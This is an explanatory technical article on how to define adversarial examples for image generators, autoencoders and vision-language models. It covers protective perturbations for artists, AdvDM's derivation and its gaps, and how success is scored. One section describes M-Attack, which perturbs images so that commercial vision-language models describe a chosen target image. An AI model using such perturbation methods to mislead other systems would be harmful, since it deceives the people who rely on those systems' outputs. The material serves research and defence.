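# Adversarial examples for generative image models: how to define them and how to test the definition

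## Background: adversarial examples and models that generate images

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine learning model makes a mistake on it, although a person would notice nothing wrong. Researchers first studied adversarial examples for image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label such as "cat". Later they looked for adversarial examples for generative models, which return pictures.

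People can feed an artist's paintings to an image generator and get new pictures in the same style. Much of the interest in adversarial examples for generators comes from the hope that artists could prevent this by publishing slightly altered copies that look the same to viewers but are useless for imitation. To judge whether a method achieves this, we need a definition of an adversarial example for generators, and the definition for classifiers does not apply without changes.

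### The definition for classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the phenomenon its name. They started from a picture that a network labelled correctly, the clean image $x$, and searched for the smallest change, the perturbation $\delta$, that would make the network $f$ return a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l,$$

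with every colour value staying inside its permitted range. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and by eye the perturbed image $x' = x + \delta$ was hard to tell from the clean one. In one set of pictures AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every perturbed image an ostrich.

A second form of the definition turns the problem round: it fixes how much the image may change and looks for the change that does most harm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this form, which comes to

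$$\text{maximise } L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to $y$. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. The two forms are not quite equivalent. The search for the smallest change returns an image only if the label changes, but the maximisation always returns one, even if the classifier still labels it correctly, so the label has to be checked afterwards.

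The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. The usual choice is the largest-change norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which equals the largest change to any single colour value. A digital image commonly stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget does not limit how many values change, so all 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image may change at once.

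Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why small changes to an image can be enough to change a model's output. In a model that multiplies each of $n$ colour values by a weight and adds up the products, moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The increase grows with the number of values, so it can be large even when each change is tiny. Their fast gradient sign method applies this idea to deep networks. It computes whether a small increase in each colour value would raise the loss, then moves the value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it. Mądry and colleagues took many smaller steps and, after each one, brought the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

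Goodfellow and colleagues also justified measuring the largest change by noting that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to one. This argument covers only changes below one step. An 8-bit image preserves a change of eight steps, so only facts about human vision could justify a budget of that size. Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted changes to capture similarity as people perceive it, and they left better measures of it to later research.

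The definition therefore has two conditions. The similarity condition, $\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon$, is a proxy for people seeing the same image. The failure condition specifies the model's error, either a wrong label or a high loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review limited to classification, expresses both conditions in words, describing an input that makes the model err "despite resembling a valid input to a human".

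For a classifier, the failure condition depends on the similarity condition, because nobody relabels the perturbed image. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows, so the original label is still correct and any other label is an error. If the change were larger, the image might show something else, and the new label might be right.

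### How the generative models work

The variational autoencoder is the closest to a classifier of the models discussed here, because it takes an image as input and should return one definite output. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how it works. An encoder network compresses the image $x$ into a short code called the latent. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each number in the latent, and the model then draws the latent at random around that mean, $z = \mu + \sigma n$, where $n$ is random noise. A second network, the decoder, turns $z$ back into an image $\hat{x}$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and keeps the latents close to a fixed, simple distribution, so a user can also draw a latent from that distribution and decode it into a new image.

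Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put an autoencoder to a different use. They trained it first, so that it would drop detail that people cannot see and keep the rest. With a reduction factor of 8, an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a latent grid of 32 by 32. They then trained a second network, the denoiser, on the latents alone. Each training step takes the latent of a real image, mixes in random noise $n$ up to a noise level $t$, and adjusts the denoiser $n_\theta$ so that it estimates that noise better:

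$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}\,\big\| n - n_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \text{text}) \big\|^2 .$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise, the denoiser gradually removes the noise, and the decoder turns the result into an image. A text encoder converts the user's prompt into vectors, and cross-attention lets each region of the picture use the words relevant to it. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in much of the research on protected images, has this design. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still explains the design by treating compression and generation as separate steps.

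An encoder that drops invisible detail apparently still lets invisible perturbations through. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports one group's finding that attacks on the denoiser alone, made directly on the latents, had little effect even with a larger budget. That group identified the encoder as the weak point.

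### Three ways to use an input image

Plain text-to-image generation takes no input image, so *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the use of an input image into two stages. In the condition stage, the system extracts some information from the image, called the condition $c$. In the generation stage, it makes new images from $c$. The contents of $c$ depend on the tool.

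Textual inversion stores an object or style as a made-up word. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, used three to five pictures of an object, or in a style, and left the text-to-image model's weights unchanged. The text encoder represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding. They added a pseudo-word, $S_*$, initialized its embedding to that of a rough description such as "cat", and put $S_*$ in prompts such as "A photo of $S_*$". Over 5,000 steps, they adjusted only that embedding to minimize the denoiser's error in predicting the noise in the sample pictures, given the prompt. A user can then ask for $S_*$ on a beach or for an oil painting of it. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) puts the size of an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 30 kilobytes, compared with more than 5 gigabytes for a model adapted with DreamBooth.

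DreamBooth needs the larger file because it changes the model itself. According to Peng and colleagues, the user trains the model further on a few pictures of the subject, while an extra term in the loss preserves what the model could already do. A prompt such as "a painting in sks style", where "sks" is the name given to the style, then makes the model use what it has learned. Here $c$ is spread through the weights, so it can't be identified as a separate object. When the pictures are one artist's work and the aim is to make new images in that artist's manner, the survey's term for this is style mimicry, whichever tool the imitator uses.

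Image-to-image generation involves no training. The encoder turns a single input image into a latent, the program adds noise up to some level $t$, and the denoiser then removes the noise, usually under a new prompt. The noisy latent is the condition. Many editing tools use this method, some with a mask that marks the region to change. The methods can also be combined, as in the style transfer that Liang and colleagues tested, where a pseudo-word supplied the artist's style and the noisy latent of another picture supplied the starting point.

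### Why the failure condition does not carry over

A classifier fails when $f(x') \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label. None of these uses has such a label. Gal and colleagues describe their results as variations that may differ from the source, which is what their users want. If the sample pictures show a cat indoors, an image of that cat on a beach is not a mistake. An autoencoder does have something like a right answer, since its output should match its input, so Kos and colleagues could define failure in 2017 by what the decoder returns.

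The outputs are also random. Two runs on the same clean image start from different noise and give different pictures, so a difference between one picture made from $x$ and one made from $x'$ does not show that the perturbation had an effect. One has to compare many outputs from each and decide how large a gap counts as failure. Measurements by Liang and colleagues show that this decision can be hard. They learned pseudo-words from aeroplane photographs perturbed at several budgets, then compared the generated images with the originals using two measures. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of images by the statistics of their network features and rises as the sets grow less alike. Precision falls as the generated images resemble the originals less.

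| Budget | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | 54.0 | 0.66 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.30 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.04 |

At a perturbation of 2/255, FID hardly changed but precision fell by more than half, so it is unclear whether the perturbation worked. Liang and colleagues reasonably call the effect significant from 4/255, but these metrics change gradually and have no equivalent of the changed label that shows an attack on a classifier has succeeded.

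Generators also have many uses, and whoever perturbs an image does not know which tool somebody else will apply to it. A perturbation that spoils textual inversion may leave image-to-image editing intact. The survey by Peng and colleagues records several such cases. DreamBooth changes the model's weights while it learns from the perturbed images, so a perturbation computed against a fixed model no longer matches the model in use. Perturbations made with one training prompt can lose their effect when the imitator uses another. For a generator, the claim that an image "fools the model" is therefore incomplete without a specified use. The 2023 definition by Liang and colleagues avoids specifying a use by requiring only that the model assign the image a low probability.

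### Attack and protection

Kos and colleagues considered an attack on two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latents instead of images. The attacker offers the sender a picture of a kitten. The sender encodes and transmits it, but the receiver's decoder produces a different image, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The sender has to accept the picture only once for the attack to work.

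In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers into five levels by how much freedom they have over the input. The strictest level allows only undetectable changes to an image that the attacker did not choose. The others allow any change that preserves the content, any input that arouses no suspicion, any input that carries some required content, and any input whatever. They found no compelling case of a real system that would hold an attacker to the strictest level. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video, because viewers will tolerate it, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They therefore counted any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, whether or not it resembles an existing input.

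Protecting images with perturbations reverses the roles. In the threat model of Peng and colleagues, the owner of the images uses the techniques of attack, perturbing them before publishing, but is called the defender. The attacker is the person who adapts a generator to them. The owner has much less freedom than the attackers above. An artist cannot swap a painting that is hard to protect for an easier one. The public also sees the perturbed image for as long as it stays online, and may study it at leisure or enlarge it. A visible pattern therefore harms the artist even if the protection works, whereas an attacker whose picture looks odd has lost one attempt. This does not prove that artists need the perturbation to be strictly invisible. Some might accept a faint texture in exchange for protection, and we cannot find out how many would by choosing a value of $\varepsilon$.

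Timing, however, favours the imitator. In the games that Gilmer and colleagues analyse, whoever moves first is at a disadvantage because the other side can study the move and adapt. The artist moves first, and imitators can later compress the file or add noise to it. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which such treatment greatly weakened the protection. The artist could respond with a larger perturbation budget, but this makes the perturbation easier to see, and the survey already reports a complaint that perturbations described as imperceptible are visible.

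### A different subject with a similar name

Other research uses generative models to make adversarial examples. A generator learns to produce images or perturbations that fool a classifier. Failure still means that the classifier gives a wrong label, so the difficulties above don't arise.

Attacks on generative models are easy to confuse with the use of generative models to fool classifiers. Liang and colleagues describe the work of Kos and colleagues as a study of how to make generative models produce images that a classifier gets wrong, but Kos and colleagues attacked the autoencoders. One of their three attacks trains a classifier on the latents, but they used it to find a perturbation that would change the reconstructed image. The word "adversarial" can also cause confusion. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator trains against a second network that learns to tell the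 generator's images from real ones. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that this differs from adversarial training in the literature on classifiers, which means adding adversarial examples to the training set.

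## Definitions based on what the model outputs

A generated picture has no correct label, but somebody can look at it and say what it shows. Kos and colleagues built their definition on this. They write $G(x)$ for an autoencoder's reconstruction of an image $x$, and they assume an oracle, a reliable judge of which class a picture belongs to. The attacker picks a target class $y_{\text{tgt}}$ and looks for the image closest to $x$ whose reconstruction belongs to that class:

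$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ORACLE}(G(x')) = y_{\text{tgt}} .$$

This is the smallest-change definition for classifiers, except that the autoencoder and the oracle together replace the classifier. For handwritten digits, the attacker might look for the smallest change to an image of a 7 that makes the autoencoder return a 0.

The definition works only if the pictures fall into classes that mean something to people, although the model doesn't have to be trained on labels. The autoencoder must also normally return a picture of the same class as its input, since otherwise we couldn't tell whether the perturbation caused a wrong reconstruction. The target class can be based on something less obvious than the digit, such as the handwriting, which a forger might want to change while keeping the digits the same.

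When one person sends latents to another, the two conditions concern different people. The sender sees $x'$ and must take it for an ordinary kitten, while the receiver sees $G(x')$ and must see whatever the attacker intended. The attacker has a copy of the autoencoder but cannot alter the transmitted data, and can influence only which picture the sender encodes. Kos and colleagues point out that encoding and decoding can also happen at different times. A surveillance system that stores its video as latents could later analyse a scene that never took place.

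### Three ways to search for the perturbation

A search by gradients cannot use a yes-or-no constraint directly, so Kos and colleagues replaced the constraint with a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and minimised

$$\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2 + \mathcal{L}(x'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the perturbation counts. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They tried three losses.

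The classifier attack first trains a small classifier $f_{\text{class}}$ on the latents, with the autoencoder's weights fixed. The attack then uses the usual cross-entropy loss between $f_{\text{class}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x'))$ and the target class, where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder. Any known attack on classifiers can minimize this loss, but the search doesn't use the decoder.

The reconstruction-loss attack needs a target image $x_{\text{tgt}}$, such as one particular 0, and works with the autoencoder's own training loss:

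$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z|x')\,\|\,p(z)\big] + R\big(G(x'),\, G(x_{\text{tgt}})\big).$$

The first term, which keeps the latent distribution $q(z|x')$ close to the simple distribution $p(z)$, is the same as in training. The second term, the reconstruction error $R$, now compares the output with the target's reconstruction rather than with the input. This attack is slow because the program has to decode an image at every step.

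The latent attack ignores the output and matches the codes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|f_{\text{enc}}(x') - z_{\text{tgt}}\big\|_2, \qquad z_{\text{tgt}} = f_{\text{enc}}(x_{\text{tgt}}).$$

If the two latents are identical, the decoder returns the target's reconstruction. The attacker can also set $z_{\text{tgt}}$ to the average latent of many images of a class, to aim for a typical 0, for example, rather than a particular one.

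Kos and colleagues ran all three attacks on two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). The table gives the mean distance between clean and perturbed images, and the time the search took.

| Attack | Mean $L_2$, MNIST | Mean $L_2$, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 MNIST images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 |
| Reconstruction loss | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 |
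| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 |

The MNIST distances correspond to a typical change of 0.105 to 0.131 per pixel. If black is 0 and white is 1, that is about 27 to 33 steps out of 255, well above the budget of 8 steps common in later research. Kos and colleagues require only that a person still recognise the original class, which is a weaker condition than requiring that nobody notice a change.

The distances are also a poor measure of whether an attack worked. The classifier attack has the smallest mean distance on SVHN, but Kos and colleagues found no setting at which it was effective on that dataset. The latent attack has the largest. When they aimed it at a single image of a zero, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros by their count. With the same kind of target, the reconstruction-loss attack produced only about 5 of 100. The two attacks did about equally well on MNIST,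 however, and the reconstruction-loss attack did better on photographs of faces.

As a control, Kos and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits and found no significant change in the reconstructions. They matched the noise to perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which is not one of the attacks in the table, so it is not a direct control for those attacks. The targeted results are better evidence that the perturbations matter, because random noise of any size is unlikely to repeatedly turn other digits into zeros.

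### When the perturbed image already looks like the target

One set of pictures in the paper shows how the definition can go wrong. Kos and colleagues ran the latent attack on the first 12 nonzero digits in the SVHN test set of house numbers, with a zero as the target. Eleven of the 12 reconstructions came out as zeros. But two of the perturbed images already look like zeros before the autoencoder processes them. Two more look like either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer focuses on the light or the dark areas.

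An autoencoder that receives a picture of a zero and returns a zero has worked correctly. In those two cases, the attack changed what the picture shows, and a sender would also see the zero. Excluding those two cases, at most ten of the 12 images meet both conditions. Also excluding the two ambiguous images, at most eight do.

The definition includes these cases because it minimises the distance without limiting it. An ordinary picture of a zero satisfies the constraint, since it reconstructs as a zero, so the search always has a solution, though it may be far from $x$. This causes little trouble for classifiers, where the solutions found were very close to the clean image. For autoencoders, the definition needs either a distance budget or a second oracle condition, $\text{ORACLE}(x') = y$, where $y$ is the class of the clean image. The oracle condition would exclude the two zeros but would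 not settle the ambiguous digits, because a single label from the oracle cannot show that a picture can be read as two different digits. Settling those would require asking several people and checking whether they agree.

In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) encountered the same problem with a modern version of the sender and the receiver. In neural image compression, software rounds the numbers in the latent and packs them into a file. The researchers looked for two different pictures that compress to identical files. The decoder must return the same picture for both, so comparing the files shows whether the attack worked, without an oracle.

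When they let an ordinary gradient search change any pixel, the search either failed to reach an exact match or turned the perturbed image into the target image. It produced useful collisions only after they masked the gradient so that the search could change only a minority of pixels, spread across the picture. They set no limit on the distortion and stopped at the first exact match, so readers have to judge from the resulting pictures whether the similarity condition holds.

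An exact match is a clear criterion for failure, but an attack can do harm without one. When Madden and colleagues ran the encoder at lower numerical precision, the search brought the latents as close together as before, yet the files almost never matched. They recommend lower precision as a defence. This makes sense for digital signatures computed from the compressed file, because an attacker needs identical files to swap the signed picture for another. It may not help a person who only looks at the decoded picture, because nearly equal latents probably decode to nearly the same image.

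### What can serve as the oracle

An attacker who needs only one success can look through the results and pick the best. Scoring thousands of images requires a program, so Kos and colleagues used the classifier they had trained on the latents. This classifier labelled 98.05% of clean MNIST digits correctly.

The classifier attack almost always succeeded when judged by this classifier alone. Accuracy on the perturbed images fell to 0% for nine of the ten target classes and to 1.98% for the other, and nearly every wrong label was the target. But many of the reconstructions did not show the target digit. When the target was 4, most of them looked like 5s. Kos and colleagues suggest that some perturbed images have latents far from anything in the training data. The classifier still gives such a latent a confident label, but the decoder cannot make a plausible digit from it. The receiver sees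 only the decoded picture, so the label should be computed from that picture rather than from the latent.

Their remedy was to encode the reconstruction again and classify that:

$$\hat{y} = f_{\text{class}}\big(f_{\text{enc}}(G(x'))\big).$$

With this loop, the success rate of the classifier attack for target 4 was 0% from every starting digit, which agrees with what the pictures show. The loop presumably helps because the search optimised the perturbed image, not its reconstruction, to fool the classifier. However, the loop still relies on the encoder under attack, and its results can be puzzling. The latent attack scored 0% from all nine other digits when the target was one randomly chosen 8, but between 12% and 100%, depending on the starting digit, when the target was the average latent of the training 8s. Almost all the reconstructions had changed class with the single 8. They may not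 have looked like 8s, or the classifier may not have recognised that particular 8 after the loop, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

A separate classifier, trained on ordinary pictures and sharing no parts with the autoencoder, would be a better stand-in for the oracle, and people could check a sample of its labels. But it would not help with images that have no classes, which is why Kos and colleagues left the classifier attack out of their experiments on faces. In those experiments, the attacker wants the output to resemble a particular target face, which it can do to a greater or lesser degree.

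### Failure by degrees

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, did without classes altogether. They chose an original image and a target image and minimised

$$\Delta(z', z_{\text{tgt}}) + C\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $z'$ is the latent of the perturbed image, $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two latents are, and $C$ sets the price of distortion. For variational autoencoders, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two latent distributions as $\Delta$. It reaches zero only when the means and the variances both agree. The latent attack of Kos and colleagues compares two points and ignores the variances.

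Tabacof and colleagues first tried to push the output itself towards the target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues thought this sounded like their own reconstruction-loss attack, which had worked well for them, but they did not know the exact set-up Tabacof and colleagues had used. Kos and colleagues also got poor results with their attack on SVHN, which suggests that the two groups may disagree less than it seems.

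With no yes-or-no test of success, Tabacof and colleagues had no obvious way to choose $C$. They took 25 pairs of images, tried 100 values of $C$ for each, and measured how far the perturbed image had moved from the original and how close the reconstruction had come to the target. The trade-off was close to a straight line until the latents matched, so each step towards the target required a proportional amount of distortion. They did not find the point they had hoped for, at which a little more distortion would suddenly change the output. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. They could still tune $C$ by hand to find compromises in which the perturbed image resembled the original and the reconstruction approached the target.

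They then made the same measurements on classifiers. The probability of the wrong label jumped suddenly, but the logits, the raw scores that the last layer converts into probabilities, changed in proportion to the distortion, as the autoencoder's output had. The failure of a classifier is therefore clear-cut in large part because of this conversion.

An oracle must label a reconstruction halfway between a 7 and a 0 as one or the other, so a gradual change in the picture becomes a sudden change in the label, at a point that depends on the oracle. Two groups with different oracles could therefore report different success rates for the same pictures. The curves that Tabacof and colleagues plotted avoid this problem, but they rely on the $L_2$ distance to measure how similar two pictures are.

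### Failure without a target

All the attacks described so far are targeted, because the attacker wants a specific wrong result. Wiyatno and colleagues define an untargeted attack on a classifier as one where any wrong result will do. The distinction matters for protected images because the artist only needs the output to be useless to the imitator, and gains nothing from making the generator return a particular picture.

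Dropping the target makes an attack on a classifier easier, because any wrong label counts as success, but it makes an attack on an autoencoder harder to define. Kos and colleagues tried to push the latent of the perturbed image as far as possible from the latent of the clean one, but the attack usually failed. The distance between two latents can always grow, so the loss has no minimum and nothing in it makes the search stop at a reasonable image.

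Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, wrote an untargeted definition with a limit. They considered an attacker who tampers with the latent $z^0$ on its way to the decoder $f_{\text{dec}}$:

$$\text{maximise } D\big(f_{\text{dec}}(z),\, f_{\text{dec}}(z^0)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - z^0\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two pictures. Their targeted version keeps the limit and minimises the distance between the decoded picture and a target, for example an entirely black image. The limit removes the trouble that Kos and colleagues had, because the latent cannot run away. It does not supply a similarity condition, however. Nobody looks at a latent, so a small change to it is not a change that people fail to see.

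One can limit the change in the input image instead of the latent, and require that $D(G(x'), G(x))$ be large while $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$. This seems to be the most natural untargeted counterpart of the oracle definition, but it still requires a threshold for "large". Lu and Chen plot output quality against attack strength and propose the area associated with the curve as a score for the whole model. They nonetheless describe quantitative evaluation of robustness in the latent space as an open problem. Because their score averages over a range of attack strengths, it is useful for comparing two autoencoders but does not determine whether a particular perturbed image is an adversarial example.

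### Models that answer in text

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in words. Let $T(x)$ be its description of image $x$. The definition carries over if the oracle compares meanings:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \text{SAME}\big(T(x'),\, T(x_{\text{tgt}})\big).$$

The oracle has to decide whether the description of the perturbed image means the same as a description of the target. Comparing the words would not be enough, because two descriptions of the same photograph, such as "a boy with a birthday cake" and "a child eating dessert", can share almost no words.

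*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which attacks commercial models whose weights the attacker cannot see. M-Attack takes random crops of the perturbed image and the target image and runs them through several image encoders that the attacker can access. It then changes the perturbed image, within a budget of 16/255, so that the encoders produce similar features for both crops. Several methods for protecting images from diffusion models also shift features. This search never uses the commercial model's answers, so they must be checked afterwards to see whether they meet the failure condition.

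The 2025 paper scores the answers in two ways. For the attack success rate, the commercial model describes both the perturbed image and the target image, a language model rates how similar the descriptions are, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. For the keyword rates, people write several keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o then matches them against the description of the perturbed image, and people review 20% of the results.

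*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an improved version of the attack, M-Attack-V2, and applies the same scoring to newer models. Each row below is based on 100 pairs of images.

| Attack and model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | Over half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
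| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 70% | 48% | 16% |
| M-Attack-V2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

The attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 95% of cases when matching one keyword counted as the same meaning, and in 13% when every keyword had to match. Requiring every keyword is probably too strict, because a person could describe a photograph correctly and leave one out. Accepting a single match is probably too generous. An older attack that Zhao and colleagues ran on GPT-6 Astra as a baseline matched at least one keyword in 13% to 14% of cases, but succeeded in 2% or less by the similarity score. Many photographs contain a person or a table, so some of those matches may be coincidence. Scoring the clean images the same way would show how often a keyword matches by chance.

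GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge for both scores and also one of the models under attack. This overlap is less worrying than the shared encoder in Kos and colleagues' experiments, because the judge compares texts and the perturbation is in the image. The judge could still give higher scores to descriptions in its own style. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both scores only approximate whether an answer conveys the target's meaning.

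Both scores also measure only whether the target's content appears, not whether the original content is gone. Suppose the clean photograph shows a dog, the target shows a child eating cake, and the model describes a child eating cake beside a dog. The answer would match every keyword, even though it also correctly describes the clean photograph. Under the definition above, this should probably not count, since the two descriptions differ. An untargeted definition would also be hard to apply here, because the answer mentions the dog but adds things that are not in the photograph.

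Answers in text can also express doubt, which a label or a reconstruction cannot. Zhao and colleagues tested an attack on GPT-o3, a model that can reason about images before it answers, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time as measured by the similarity score. In some cases the response mentioned suspicious artefacts in the picture, but the final answer still described the target. A program that reads only the final answer would be fooled, whereas a person who also reads the mention of artefacts has some reason to distrust the answer. The oracle's verdict can therefore depend on how much of the response it receives.

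## Definitions based on the probability the model gives an image

Textual inversion returns a pseudo-word instead of a reconstruction, so there is no single output picture for an oracle to check. Liang and colleagues based their definition on something else, the probability that the model gives an image. A generative model with weights $\theta$ learns a distribution $p_\theta$ over images, and training tries to make $p_\theta$ high for real pictures. Their Definition 3.1 takes a real image $x$ and calls $x' = x + \delta$ an adversarial example for a diffusion model if

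$$\delta = \arg\min_{\delta}\; p_\theta(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

$\delta$ is the perturbation within the budget that makes the image least probable. The image should still look ordinary to people, but the model should fail to recognise it as real. A tool that extracts features from the image should then produce a condition $c$ that describes it badly.

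The similarity condition is the same as for classifiers. Liang and colleagues assume that a small $\varepsilon$ makes the perturbation invisible, but Cho, Ko and Kang (2026), in *SRAP*, found that fine patterns in their perturbations could remain visible despite the limit. The failure condition is new and needs no label or target.

### From the definition to the algorithm

Nobody can compute $p_\theta(x')$ for a diffusion model directly. Many different chains of noisy versions, from pure noise $x_T$ down to a nearly clean $x_1$, can end in the same image. The probability of the image adds up all of them:

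$$p_\theta(x') = \int p_\theta(x', x_{1:T})\, dx_{1:T},$$

where $x_{1:T}$ stands for the whole chain. Liang and colleagues replace the integral with an average over chains sampled from some distribution $u$, and then change the objective in three steps:

$$\min_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[p_\theta(x', x_{1:T})\big] \;\to\; \max_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[-\log p_\theta(x', x_{1:T})\big] \;\to\; \max_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[-\log \frac{p_\theta(x', x_{1:T})}{q(x_{1:T}|x')}\right] \;\to\; \max_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[\mathcal{L}_{DM}(x')\big].$$

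Here $q(x_{1:T}|x')$ is the fixed process that adds noise to an image during training, and $\mathcal{L}_{DM}$ is the training loss. The original has equals signs where the arrows stand. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, write the loss as the denoiser's error in predicting the noise:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\big\|n - n_\theta(x'_t, t)\big\|^2, \qquad x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n .$$

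As the noise level $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 and less of the image remains. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase this error.

Liang and colleagues call their algorithm AdvDM. For a latent diffusion model it repeats the following steps 40 times:

1. Encode the current image into a latent.
2. Pick a noise level at random, all levels being equally likely, and add noise to the latent up to that level.
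3. Run the denoiser and measure its error.
4. Move each colour value by 1/255 in the direction that increases the error.
5. Bring back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the clean image.

This is the many-step attack of Mądry and colleagues with fresh noise at every step. The paper's shorter listing omits the last step. Without that step, a value could move by 40/255. Forty steps took about 6 seconds per image. Using 1,000 steps disrupted the generated images more but took 167 seconds, so 40 is a compromise between strength and time.

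### Gaps in the derivation

The trouble starts with the average over sampled chains. Sampling from $u$ picks some chains more often than others, and a correct estimate has to divide by $u$ to compensate:

$$p_\theta(x') = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x', x_{1:T})}{u(x_{1:T})}\right].$$

Liang and colleagues leave out the division, so their average is not the probability of the image.

The next step replaces the average probability with the average negative logarithm of the probability, which can change which perturbation is selected. Suppose there are only two chains. Their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.1 under perturbation A, and 0.5 and 0.001 under perturbation B. The average probability is 0.1 for A and about 0.25 for B, so minimising it selects A. The average negative logarithm is 2.3 for A and 3.8 for B, so maximising it selects B. A perturbation can raise the average negative logarithm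 a lot by making a single chain extremely improbable, even if the others stay likely.

Adding $\log q$ does not distort the search if its average is the same for every $x'$. Liang and colleagues justify this step by saying that $q$ has fixed parameters that do not depend on the image, but only its variance is fixed. Its mean changes with the image, as the formula for $x'_t$ shows. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) give a better reason in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*. When the samples come from $q$ itself, the average of $\log q$ depends only on the spread of the added noise, which is constant. If the samples came from somewhere else, such as noisy versions of the clean image, the average would vary with $x'$ and distort the search. Liang and colleagues sampled from $q$ because it worked well in their experiments, but their derivation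 also requires it.

Choosing $u = q$ from the start gives a shorter route that avoids all of these problems. The corrected average is then exact, and the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms gives

$$-\log p_\theta(x') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[-\log \frac{p_\theta(x', x_{1:T})}{q(x_{1:T}|x')}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average training loss. (Liang and colleagues print this inequality without the average, but it need not hold for a single chain.) The loss is an upper bound on $-\log p_\theta$. Training lowers this bound, which guarantees that the probability of a training image is at least some value. But whatever the choice of $u$, an attack that raises the bound does not guarantee that the probability falls. If $-\log p_\theta(x')$ is 90 and the loss is 100, a perturbation could raise the loss to 150 without changing the probability.

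The difference between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q(x_{1:T}|x')$ to $p_\theta(x_{1:T}|x')$, which measures how badly the model's reverse process matches the noising process for that image. Training tends to keep this divergence small for images like the training data, but nothing keeps it small for the different kind of images the attack searches for. To be sure of lowering the probability, the attack would have to raise a lower bound on $-\log p_\theta$.

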